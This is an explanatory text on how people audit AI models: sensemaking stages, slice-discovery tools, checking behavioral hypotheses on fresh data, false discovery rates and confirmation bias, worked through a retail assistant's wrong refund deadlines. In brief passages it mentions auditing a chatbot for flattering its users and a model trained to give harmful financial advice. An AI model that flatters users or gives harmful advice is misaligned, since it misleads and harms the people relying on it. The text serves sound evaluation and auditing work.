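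Data/frame theory also predicts that the order of observations matters. Two auditors who read the same 20 conversations may well reach different conclusions if one starts with rude replies and the other with wrong dates, because this gives them different anchors. The six stages give no reason to expect this difference if both auditors finish reading.

In the StarCraft study, some pairs of students missed a new base very early in the match, when there was so little to watch that overload is an unlikely explanation. They may have overlooked the base because their frame was that fighting decides matches. But the study was not designed to compare the two theories, and some of those students may simply have been looking elsewhere.

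An audit team that suspects losses between stages should give its auditors better search tools, while one that suspects fixation should bring in someone who hasn't yet heard the leading explanation.

### A framework for AI models

Cabrera and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI in *What Did My AI Learn?* (2022). They treated forming a mental model of an AI system, as data scientists do, as a kind of sensemaking, and used that view to derive four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment.

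The last stage differs most from the model for intelligence analysts, which ends with a presentation. An auditor can test an explanation by giving the AI model a new input, whereas an analyst cannot rerun Philippine politics to check a theory about the army. Auditors who run such tests can therefore discover much more easily that an explanation is wrong.

Cabrera and colleagues evaluated the framework by showing that existing tools for analyzing AI models fit into it. They also used it to design a new tool, AIFinnity, for models that handle both images and text. Ten data scientists used AIFinnity to choose an image-captioning model, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers found that the tool's sequence of steps matched how the participants thought, and that it helped them discover and check a variety of model behaviors.

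This is encouraging but limited support. All ten participants used a tool built around the framework, so they had little chance to show that they would naturally work another way. The task was also easier than many audits. Anyone can compare a caption with its photograph, but a wrong refund deadline is harder to spot. Someone choosing a model can stop once one looks better, while an auditor has to keep looking for failures in the model being audited.

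Rastogi and colleagues based AdaTest++, their tool for auditing language models, on this framework. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* uses it to explain a method that automates the schema stage. The method runs several models on the same inputs and groups the inputs by which models gave matching answers. The user forms hypotheses from these groups and assesses them by examining the inputs.

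The retailer could similarly compare an old and a new version of its assistant, grouping together the conversations in which the two gave different deadlines. If only the new version had the flaw, that group would contain many of the conversations with two orders. An auditor wouldn't need to suspect beforehand that the number of orders mattered, but would still have to notice the pattern. If both versions made the same mistake, those conversations would be in the group where the versions agreed, which would hide the flaw.

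### The refund flaw in four stages

The retailer's audit can stall at each of the four stages.

To be surprised by a wrong deadline, the auditor has to come across one, which is unlikely in a small random sample, and then recognize that it is wrong. Commoncog's article describes a nurse who realized that a premature baby was ill while the monitors still looked normal, because she knew how that baby usually behaved. An auditor similarly needs to know what the assistant should say.

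Suppose the auditor gets past this and looks at refund deadlines in general. A search finds 5,000 conversations in which the assistant stated a deadline, including all 200 that mention two orders. The auditor reads a random sample of 250, which takes a little over eight hours, and checks every date. On average, such a sample will contain four wrong deadlines and ten conversations that mention two orders. The table shows how one such sample could look when sorted in two ways.

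| Sorted by | Group | Conversations | Wrong deadlines | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Clothing | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Product | Electronics | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Product | Kitchenware | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Product | Toys | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Product | Garden | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Number of orders | One | 240 | 0 | 0% |
| Number of orders | Two | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Both halves of the table contain the same conversations, but the flaw is visible only in the second sorting, which the auditor may never try. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) distinguishes explicit schemas from tacit ones, which people use without spelling them out. The product labels in the auditor's spreadsheet are an explicit schema. The assumption that each conversation concerns a single order is tacit, and it is difficult to question because nobody has written it down.

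Clothing has the highest error rate by coincidence, but an auditor who sorts by product could easily build an explanation on its two errors and start wondering what is special about clothing returns. When four errors fall at random among five equal groups, at least two of them land in the same group about 80% of the time. The assistant also got 48 of the 50 clothing deadlines right, and the clothing explanation doesn't cover the errors in electronics and kitchenware. Whether the auditor takes this evidence seriously may depend on how many hours they have already spent sorting by product.

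**Assessment.** To check the clothing hypothesis, the auditor reads 50 new clothing conversations that state a deadline. If clothing makes no difference, each has a 1.6% chance of containing an error, the same as for deadlines in general. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.016)^50 ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

So the auditor is more likely than not to find another wrong clothing deadline, and may take it as support for a false hypothesis. Testing the right hypothesis would give a much clearer result, because 50 new conversations with two orders would contain about 20 errors. An auditor who had never seen a result that clear might not realize how weak one extra error is as evidence.

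A failure at one stage can easily look like a failure at another. If the auditor sorts a large enough sample by the wrong feature and reports that wrong deadlines are rare and seem random, a manager might wrongly conclude that the sample was too small.

### Gathering evidence and combining it

Research on spreadsheets gives some idea of how people divide their effort between these stages. In *End-User Debugging Strategies*, Grigoreanu, Burnett and colleagues (2012) studied people who were not professional programmers as they tried to work out whether a spreadsheet was correct. The researchers built a sensemaking model of debugging from their observations and used it to classify what the participants did and said.

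Foraging was common, much as it was among the IBM programmers. Grigoreanu and colleagues also identified two successful strategies for moving through the model, along with sequences of steps that led to progress and others associated with trouble. These sequences matter for auditing because they suggest that success depends both on how much evidence people gather and on how they move between gathering and interpreting it.

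The time people spend on a step is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes them. A person may spend most of an hour gathering evidence because gathering is slow, or because the evidence so far makes no sense and collecting more feels like progress. The Xerox team spent most of its time extracting data from manuals, but its changes to the schema made the computer's comparisons possible.

Faster search would help an auditor who has too few cases, but it would do little for one who has already found four wrong deadlines and filed them under three products. A tool designer who watches auditors search all day could therefore overestimate how much faster search would help. Russell and colleagues similarly warned in 1993 that speeding up information retrieval "by itself may help very little".

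## From a group of failures to a stated hypothesis

When an auditor has filed the same mistake under three products, software can suggest a better way to group the errors. In slice discovery, a program clusters a model's errors into groups called slices. A person then looks at each slice and describes what its members have in common. That description is a behavioral hypothesis, such as "the model fails on photographs taken in snow".

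### How software groups failures

The earliest tools relied on metadata, such as the retailer's product labels (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025, *BehaviorBox*), so they could find a weak group only if somebody had already recorded the feature that defined it. Later tools use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for inputs. Inputs with similar content get similar lists, so the software can group similar photographs without labels.

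Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two such tools, Domino and PlaneSpot. Domino clusters images using the audited model's predictions, the correct answers, and embeddings from CLIP, a separate model that handles both images and text. It returns the clusters where predictions and answers differ most. PlaneSpot clusters images using the audited model's activations and its confidence in each prediction. It ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favors large clusters as well as ones with high error rates.

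Both tools need outputs that are already labeled as right or wrong. Many photograph collections come with the right answers, but the retailer would first have to check all 5,000 stated deadlines, which would take about 167 hours at two minutes each. The embedding also has to capture the feature that matters. If it mostly captures subject matter, conversations about shoes and kettles will land in different clusters, as they did in the auditor's spreadsheet. *ProbeLLM* (2026) presents a system for diagnosing language models that tries to avoid this by including the model's answer and the verdict on it in the embedding. The clusters should then reflect how the model fails as well as what the input is about.

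### When a hypothesis counts as correct

Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether people's descriptions of slices were true of the model, so they needed a definition of "true". Let f be the model, D all the images of one kind of object, and Φ the images in D that fit the description. The performance gap is

Gap(f, Φ) = (accuracy of f on D) − (accuracy of f on Φ)

and the hypothesis is correct if the gap is larger than a threshold, τ. They set τ at 20 percentage points. If a model detects 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 37 points and "stop signs in snow" is a correct hypothesis. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the error in a slice must exceed the error in the whole population by a set amount. It also explains why these tools need data that the model didn't train on: a model gets nearly all of its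 training examples right, so its few errors there reveal little.

In the refund example, the assistant gets 98.4% of all stated deadlines right but only 60% when the customer mentions two orders. The gap is 38.4 points, so the hypothesis about two orders passes easily. The clothing hypothesis has a gap of zero.

A 20-point threshold suits a model that fails often. Suppose the assistant also got 10% of deadlines wrong for express deliveries. That is about six times its usual error rate of 1.6%, but the gap is only 8.4 points, so the hypothesis that it makes more deadline errors on express deliveries would count as incorrect. An auditor of a mostly accurate model needs a lower threshold, or a rule that uses the ratio of the error rates instead of the difference.

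### Fifteen people describe sixty slices

Johnson and colleagues trained an image model to detect everyday objects and chose five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that picked the model's errors at random, for a total of 60 slices.

The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course or worked in machine learning or computer vision. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. Participants first looked at 40 random photographs of the object to learn what was normal. For each slice they then saw 20 photographs, with red borders around the model's errors. They described the group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard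 the description had been to write. They produced 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and set the other 44 aside.

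| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Participants found slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about four more images per slice. But only Domino's slices led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses than random errors did.

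Earlier evaluations had often judged a tool by whether people could find a description that fitted most of a slice. Johnson and colleagues tested this measure on slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. The number of images that fitted a description was almost uncorrelated with the size of the performance gap (0.08) and with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools. An auditor therefore has no good reason to be more confident in a description because it fits nearly every example.

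### Why a description can fit every example and still be wrong

Johnson and colleagues were not surprised by this result, because the tools are built to return errors. Suppose a model detects the giraffe in 70% of all giraffe photographs. It also detects the giraffe in 70 of the 100 photographs that show one beside a fence, so the fence makes no difference. A slice discovery tool then picks out 20 of those 100, most of which the model got wrong.

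| Giraffes beside a fence | Photographs | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| Photographs the tool shows | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| Photographs the tool leaves out | 80 | 16 | 80% |

A person looks at the 20 photographs and writes "giraffes beside a fence". The description fits every one of them, and the model's accuracy on them is 40 points below its usual level. But the model has its usual accuracy across all photographs of giraffes beside a fence, so the hypothesis that it does worse on such photographs is false.

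A statistical test on the same 20 photographs would be even more misleading. The tool chose them partly because they were errors, so their error rate is weak evidence about the group. The test would treat them as a random draw from the 100. The chance of 14 or more errors in such a draw is about 1 in 25,000, so the result would wrongly look like overwhelming evidence.

Testing the description on the 80 photographs that the tool left out would mislead in the other direction, because the tool has already removed many of the errors. The model looks ten points better on those photographs than on giraffes in general. A fair test needs either new photographs of giraffes beside fences or a random sample from the whole group, including those the tool chose.

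Several participants in the study asked to see more than 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others while writing, to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also search for examples that contradict a hypothesis.

### How far the results reach

The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. The full version of *Where Does My Model Underperform?* reports that the model recognized broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical broccoli photographs but in only 58% of all of them. If the model succeeded on 60% of a described group, that group would be 28 points below the typical photographs but two points above the full set. When the researchers compared each group with all photographs of the object, only 37% of hypotheses were correct. When they also changed how CLIP searched for matching photographs, the figure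 rose to 68%. Domino came first and random errors last in every version, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

The samples were also small. If the model's true accuracy is 70% on both a group and typical photographs, a check with 15 matching images will show a gap of more than 20 points about 6% of the time. With 40 images, this falls to about 1%. The 44 excluded hypotheses may matter more, because a description that matches few photographs often describes a rare group, like the retailer's customers with two orders.

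The participants were students describing objects that a four-year-old could recognize, and they studied only one vision model with tools that were current in 2023. Doctors or content moderators who know their material well might describe slices better. Some descriptions are also hard to test because they are vague. For example, two people may disagree about which stop signs count as "far away from the camera".

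People looking at the same slice often formed different hypotheses. All three readers wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed on 30%. True agreement may be lower, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. For one slice, all three readers wrote that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza, but most slices were less obvious. Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which asked readers to describe a single group per slice. In a pilot study without that rule, people often described two groups joined by "or".

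Johnson and colleagues think such disagreement can be useful, since a team could discuss several candidate explanations instead of settling on one. If three people read the retailer's wrong deadlines, and one blames two orders, another long conversations and the third sale items, the team has three hypotheses to test. An auditor working alone would probably have only one, and there is a good chance it would be wrong.

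### When a language model writes the hypothesis

Participants took 30 to 55 minutes to describe 12 slices, and a large audit can produce hundreds of slices, so researchers have started using language models to write the descriptions. Johnson and colleagues noted in 2023 that automatic descriptions were often nonsensical. Newer ones usually read well, so the false ones are harder to spot.

Hypotheses can come from several kinds of material. *ProbeLLM* gives a language model typical failures from a cluster, failures near its edge, and the most similar inputs that the audited model handled correctly, so that the description includes where the failure stops. *GH-ESD* (2025), which deals with errors in locating objects in images, uses a language model to help propose failure patterns before statistical checks begin. Other systems start from a sparse autoencoder, a program that turns a model's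 activations into a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. Many features match a recognizable idea, such as mentions of dogs.

Some of these systems check a description only against the examples that produced it. BehaviorBox, for instance, looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each feature, it takes up to 50 words, with their contexts, that activate the feature most strongly. If the two models differ enough on those words, it keeps the feature and prompts a language model for a label. It then gives that model the label and examples again, and the model can keep, rewrite or reject the label. This can catch a label that doesn't fit the examples, but as the giraffe example shows, a label can fit every example and still be wrong about the wider group.

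Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also checked hypotheses on the responses that had suggested them. They compared chatbots on 1,000 prompts and found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. They confirmed this by having a language model check every response for the behavior, including those where the autoencoder feature was absent. This is a stronger test than rereading the best examples. A difference of 20 points on 1,000 prompts is too large to be chance, even after a search through some 60,000 features, but it could be smaller on other kinds of prompts.

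### Checking the statements on fresh data

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, separated these two kinds of check. They used one set of prompts to write hypotheses about how two models differ, then tested the hypotheses on 500 others. Their "acceptance rate" is the share of hypotheses that a judge accepts on the original data. On the new prompts they measured frequency, or how often the described behavior appears, and accuracy, or how often the behavior, when it appears, points to the right model. One hypothesis said that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. It applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, a frequency of 3.4%, but its accuracy was 100%. A single score combining frequency and accuracy could have made this finding look weak.

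Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They grouped prompts by topic, collected answers from a model before and after someone modified it, and had a language model write one hypothesis per group from about 20 pairs of answers. A second language model then read the hypothesis and a new answer from the same topic, without being told which version had written the answer, and scored how well the answer matched each version. The researchers kept a hypothesis only if these scores reliably separated the two versions after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Writing and testing each hypothesis cost about nine cents.

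On a set of 135 topics about personality and values, an average of 108 hypotheses survived for a model that had learned from another model's written reasoning. For a model in which the researchers had edited ten facts, 41 survived. None survived for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which suggests that the test is good at rejecting invented differences. But when the prompts instead asked the models to complete factual texts, 10 of 50 hypotheses about the Harry Potter model survived, and they described vaguer and less accurate answers. An auditor who had used only the first set of topics might have concluded that the training had no side effects.

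A hypothesis that survives can still describe a slight difference. For the model with edited facts, the average score on the 135 topics was 0.63. Given one answer from each version, the second language model would correctly tell which was which 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Pope and colleagues also warn that a surviving hypothesis may not be right in every detail. Many hypotheses combine several differences in tone and content, and the whole can pass because one of them is real.

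### Hypotheses that experts like

Asking experts to judge a hypothesis may not be a good substitute for testing it. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a language model's behavior changed as it trained on the strategy game Diplomacy. In one method, a language model wrote hypotheses from summaries of the game transcripts. Two other methods used features from a sparse autoencoder, one taking them singly and the other in groups with related meanings. Three experts judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring further, and the ones from summaries got the highest average rating, 0.90 out of 1.

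The researchers then showed language models two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the answers. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from summaries (21%) passed, compared with 45% of those from single features and 90% of those from grouped features.

This test favored the features because the excerpts were about 250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while hypotheses from summaries often describe strategies that unfold over a whole game. The excerpts also came from the training run that had produced the hypotheses, and the researchers chose some excerpts because they showed the hypothesized behavior, so the hypotheses might not hold for another run. Still, the results show that experts' approval of a hypothesis is poor evidence that it will help anyone recognize the behavior.

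People struggled with the same task. In a study with 32 participants and 18 hypotheses, the most useful hypothesis raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Several of the excerpts for that hypothesis contained no foreign language, so participants were looking for a missing cue.

### How many unchecked hypotheses are false

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI-written hypotheses fail on new data. The researchers asked language models to find patterns in another model's behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing a disproportionate number of right-handed people. They then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Nobody has a full list of the true patterns, so the researchers used the test results to estimate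 the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real.

In the table, "self-report" means asking the model about its own behavior. True findings are averages per run.

| Method | False, text tasks | True findings, text tasks | False, image tasks | True findings, image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1.0 | 67% | 3.6 |
| Self-report with a statistical test | 1% | 0.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
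| Investigator agent | 27% | 4.0 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with a statistical test | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 2.4 |
| DISCO | under 1% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

Without a test, about a quarter of the investigator agent's findings on text tasks and about half of those on image tasks were false. Checking may be the easier step, as Sheshadri and colleagues concluded, but the agent in this experiment chose when to stop gathering evidence and often stopped too soon.

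The statistical test uses half of the queries to find hypotheses and the other half to check them. Each hypothesis gets an e-value, which is roughly the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting repeatedly against the claim that the pattern doesn't exist. If the method allows for K hypotheses and the auditor will tolerate a false share of α, the auditor can accept the k strongest as long as each has an e-value of at least

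K / (α × k)

If an auditor tests ten hypotheses with a tolerance of 10%, a hypothesis accepted on its own needs an e-value of at least 100. If the auditor accepts five together, each needs only 20. Testing more hypotheses raises the threshold for all of them, because each one adds another chance of a lucky result.

Across the methods Madras and colleagues tried, this protection reduced the number of true findings by 36% on average. Their own method, DISCO, avoids much of this loss by dropping weak hypotheses early and basing the standard on the number of hypotheses it actually tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. But the researchers specified what sort of behavior every method should look for, and an auditor looking for unlisted failures has no such hint. Madras and colleagues also caution that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts used to test it.

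Testing on fresh data can rule out false hypotheses, but it can't add a hypothesis that nobody proposed. Kempf and colleagues ran both of their methods on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, though they reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. When the researchers investigated why, they found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts, so there were no failures to group.

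## How auditors test a hypothesis, and how confirmation bias enters

An auditor with a hypothesis has to choose which inputs to test it on, and a poor choice can make a false hypothesis look true. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with a puzzle. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted.

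People soon guessed something like "numbers that go up by 2". They tried sets such as 6, 8, 10, got a yes each time, and often became confident. But the rule was "any increasing numbers". Every set that goes up by 2 also fits that rule, so people who tried only such sets couldn't find out that they were wrong. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have shown them, because it would have got a yes without going up by 2 each time.

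Wason saw this as a bias toward confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people were following a general strategy, which they called positive testing, that often works well. Positive testing means trying cases where the effect should appear if the hypothesis is true, while negative testing means trying cases where it should not.

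### What positive tests can reveal

Suppose the retailer's assistant gives a wrong refund deadline whenever a customer mentions two orders, and only then. The table shows which kind of test could prove various hypotheses wrong.

| The auditor thinks the assistant fails when | Compared with the truth, this is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer mentions two orders that include shoes | Too narrow | No | Yes |
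| The customer mentions any order | Too broad | Yes | No |
| The conversation is long | Partly overlapping | Yes | Yes |
| The customer mentions two orders | Exactly right | No | No |

Wason's puzzle is an example of the first row, where positive tests can't expose a mistake. Auditors don't know which row describes their case, but Klayman and Ha showed that someone in this position can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake.

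Let t be the share of all conversations that contain the failure, and h the share that fit the hypothesis. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. The failures outside the hypothesis make up z⁻(1 − h) of all conversations, so the failures inside it make up t − z⁻(1 − h). Dividing by h gives the failure rate inside the hypothesis, and subtracting that from 1 gives

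z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻(1 − h)/h

If the hypothesis covers about as many conversations as the failure does, then h = t and the formula simplifies to z⁺ = z⁻(1 − t)/t. Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to refute the hypothesis whenever the failure affects less than half of all conversations.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a failure, and the auditor's hypothesis also covers 2,000 conversations, but only 1,000 of them contain the failure. A positive test, which checks a conversation the hypothesis covers, has a 50% chance of finding a counterexample. A negative test, which checks a conversation it doesn't cover, has a chance of 1,000 in 98,000, or about 1%, because the failure is rare among those conversations.

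An easier way to find out whether a hypothesis is too narrow is to start from known failures and check how many fit it. In this example, half of them don't. But the auditor must have collected those failures without using the hypothesis. If they came from a search for conversations with two orders, all of them will mention two orders.

Most model failures are also less regular than Wason's rule. The retailer's assistant gets the deadline wrong in 40% of two-order conversations, so one correct deadline doesn't refute a hypothesis about when it fails. Klayman and Ha extended their analysis to such cases and found that positive tests still tend to be more informative when the effect is rare.

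Irregular failures make it harder to notice that a hypothesis is too broad. Suppose the auditor thinks the errors occur when a conversation mentions two or more items. Of the 5,000 conversations that state a deadline, 400 fit that description, including all 200 with two orders. The model errs in 80 of the 400, or 20%, which is over 12 times the usual 1.6%. Positive tests would seem to support the hypothesis, and the auditor would discover the mistake only by separating the one-order conversations from the two-order ones.

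Whether a hypothesis that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too broad depends on what engineers do with it. If they fix the assistant only for orders that include shoes, other customers will keep getting wrong dates. A hypothesis that is too broad may waste some engineering time but is less likely to leave customers with wrong dates.

### When a test cannot fail

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) distinguishes it from positive testing, which people use on a hypothesis they have not yet accepted. Positive testing can be sensible, and a person who runs negative tests can still explain away the results.

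Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose to ask how the person would liven up a party. Introverts can answer that question as easily as extroverts, so the answer is weak evidence of personality. "Do you enjoy parties?" is also a positive test, but it would separate introverts from extroverts much better.

Auditors of language models can easily make the same mistake. Someone who suspects that a chatbot flatters its users might ask it to say something nice about an essay. A chatbot with no tendency to flatter would also comply, so the compliment is not evidence of flattery. Asking the chatbot for its opinion of a bad essay would be a better test.

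### Practitioners using AdaTest++

In 2023, Rastogi and colleagues watched people test hypotheses about language models. Companies have since replaced those models, so the particular failures matter less now than how people searched for them.

The researchers started from AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg built in 2022. The auditor gives AdaTest a few test inputs, and a language model writes similar ones. The tool runs these on the audited model. The auditor then discards invalid tests, marks the others "Pass" or "Fail" and sorts them into topic folders. The language model uses the results to write the next batch.

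Rastogi and colleagues thought this gave the auditor too little control. Their version, AdaTest++, has a box where the auditor can ask for particular tests in ordinary words. It also has a folder tree that shows the passes and failures in each folder, and a third label, "Not sure".

Rastogi and colleagues then interviewed six researchers while they audited a program that labels text as positive or negative. Each had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. These experts used what they already knew about such programs, such as that sarcasm and negation cause trouble. They also formed hypotheses from failures. One expert saw the program label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would fail on other sentences with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five fill-in-the-blank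 requests and added them to the tool.

Six practitioners from a technology company, including engineers and project managers, then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three started with 13 topics, such as age and religion, and looked for bias about people's identity in a Microsoft program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.

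| | Sentiment program | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures saved per person | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passes saved per person | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" per person | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Share of failures from tests the language model wrote | 80% | 64% |

On average, participants found 0.83 failures a minute. Earlier studies reported 0.2 to 0.5 a minute for checklists and 0.6 to 2 for the original AdaTest, but their participants had an easier task because they were given a topic and some tests to start from.

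Some participants tested their ideas well. One suspected that the bot invented proofs, and requested some questions asking for proof of true statements and some asking for proof of false ones. But Rastogi and colleagues saw signs of confirmation bias. A participant who suspected bias against Mormons asked the tool only for sentences showing such bias. If the program labels those sentences negative, it may be reacting to their hostile wording. To learn whether the word "Mormon" matters, the participant also needed neutral sentences about Mormons, and preferably the same sentences with other groups substituted.

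Two participants who thought the bot couldn't do arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. Suppose it got 6 of 20 sums wrong and an auditor saved only those six. Anyone looking at the saved sums later would see a failure rate of 100% instead of 30% and could not work out which sums were too hard for the bot.

The study can't show how common this bias is or whether AdaTest++ reduces it. Six people are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and none of them did the same tasks without the tool. The instructions may also have encouraged the behavior, since they asked for failures and a correct sum doesn't count as a failure. People found 0.83 failing tests a minute, many of them variations on one idea, but that figure doesn't measure how often their hypotheses were right.

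Having a language model write the tests doesn't necessarily remove confirmation bias. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had language models play games like Wason's and found that those relying more on positive tests were much less likely to discover the rule. The games' design made positive tests mostly uninformative, so this doesn't prove that positive testing is harmful in general. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which also uses Wason's task to measure confirmation bias in language models, notes, as Klayman and Ha did, that a positive test can refute a hypothesis that is too broad. Still, an auditor who asks a language model for "more tests like these" may not get cases where the hypothesis might fail.

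### Comparing two orders with one

Suppose the retailer's auditor writes down the hypothesis that two orders cause wrong deadlines, pulls 20 new conversations with two orders, and finds eight errors. That alone doesn't show that the number of orders matters, because the assistant might get 40% of all deadlines wrong. An auditor who hadn't read a random sample first wouldn't know whether it does.

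The auditor therefore reads 20 conversations with one order and finds no errors. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of such a lopsided result if the number of orders made no difference. In that case the eight errors could have fallen on any of the 40 conversations. There are 76,904,685 ways to choose eight conversations from 40, and in 125,970 of them all eight have two orders. The chance is

125,970 / 76,904,685 ≈ 0.0016

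Doubling this, to include the equally extreme case in which all eight have one order, gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the auditor had read half as much and found four errors in ten against none in ten, the p-value would be 0.087, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

So the two groups probably differ, but the number of orders may not be the reason. Customers with two orders have more to explain and tend to write longer messages, and the length of the messages may be causing the assistant's mistakes. Intelligence analysts weigh rival explanations with a formal method called analysis of competing hypotheses, but here the auditor can simply work out where the two explanations predict different results.

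| 20 conversations of each type | Expected errors if orders matter | Expected errors if length matters |
|---|---|---|
| Short, one order | 0 | 0 |
| Long, one order | 0 | 8 |
| Short, two orders | 8 | 0 |
| Long, two orders | 8 | 8 |

If the two-order conversations in the first comparison were long and the one-order conversations short, the auditor compared the first row with the last. Both explanations predict the same numbers for those rows, so reading hundreds more such conversations would make the p-value tiny without showing which explanation is right. The explanations predict different numbers for the middle rows, so 20 long conversations with one order and 20 short ones with two would probably be enough to tell them apart, unless the flaw needs both a long message and two orders. In that case both middle rows would show no errors, and the auditor would need the last row to see that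 the flaw still existed.

Stored conversations may include very few short messages about two orders, but the auditor can write some. The auditor can also take a message that produced a wrong deadline, delete the second order, and add harmless text to restore the length. One correct answer to the edited message isn't enough, because if the model gets the original wrong 40% of the time, it would still answer correctly 60% of the time if the edit made no difference. In that case, the chance of ten correct answers in ten runs would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

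### False alarms from many comparisons

An auditor who doesn't yet suspect the number of orders may compare error rates by product, country, day of the week and dozens of other features. Researchers often treat a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference. If an auditor runs 40 independent tests and none of the features matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is

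1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

On average there will be two. Overlapping features, such as product and price, make the tests less independent and change the exact figure, but the risk remains.

The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each p-value must be below 0.00125, so the refund result of 0.003 would no longer be significant. If the auditor read 30 conversations of each kind and the error rates stayed the same, there would be 12 errors in one group and none in the other, giving a p-value of about 0.0001, well below the corrected threshold.

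Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. De Heide, writing about testing in science, considers this standard often too strict for exploratory work. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/40. If the auditor had five results at 0.003, all five would pass, because the threshold for the fifth is 0.00625.

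Both corrections require auditors to know how many tests they ran, but they rarely keep count. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes an analyst who filters a chart of men and women by salary and runs one formal test on a difference that looks interesting. Each earlier glance at a filtered chart was also a test, because the analyst would have followed up a different pattern if one had appeared. An auditor who sorts a spreadsheet by ten columns and investigates the most striking one has likewise run ten tests.

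Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often this misleads people. They generated artificial data about sleep and shopping, so they knew which patterns were real. They asked 28 moderately experienced analysts to explore the data with charts and report any reliable observations, for example, that people over 55 sleep less. More than 60% of the reported observations were false.

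The researchers used eye tracking and interviews to reconstruct the comparisons people made but did not report. According to Garg and Wang's lecture slides on the experiment (2022, in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*), each person reported about 5.5 observations and made about 22 other comparisons. The slides also give the share of false findings left after three kinds of check.

| Check | Share of accepted findings that were false |
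|---|---|
| Significance test on the data already explored | 11% |
| Significance test on new data | 4.6% |
| Test on the explored data, corrected for all comparisons, reported or not | 6% |

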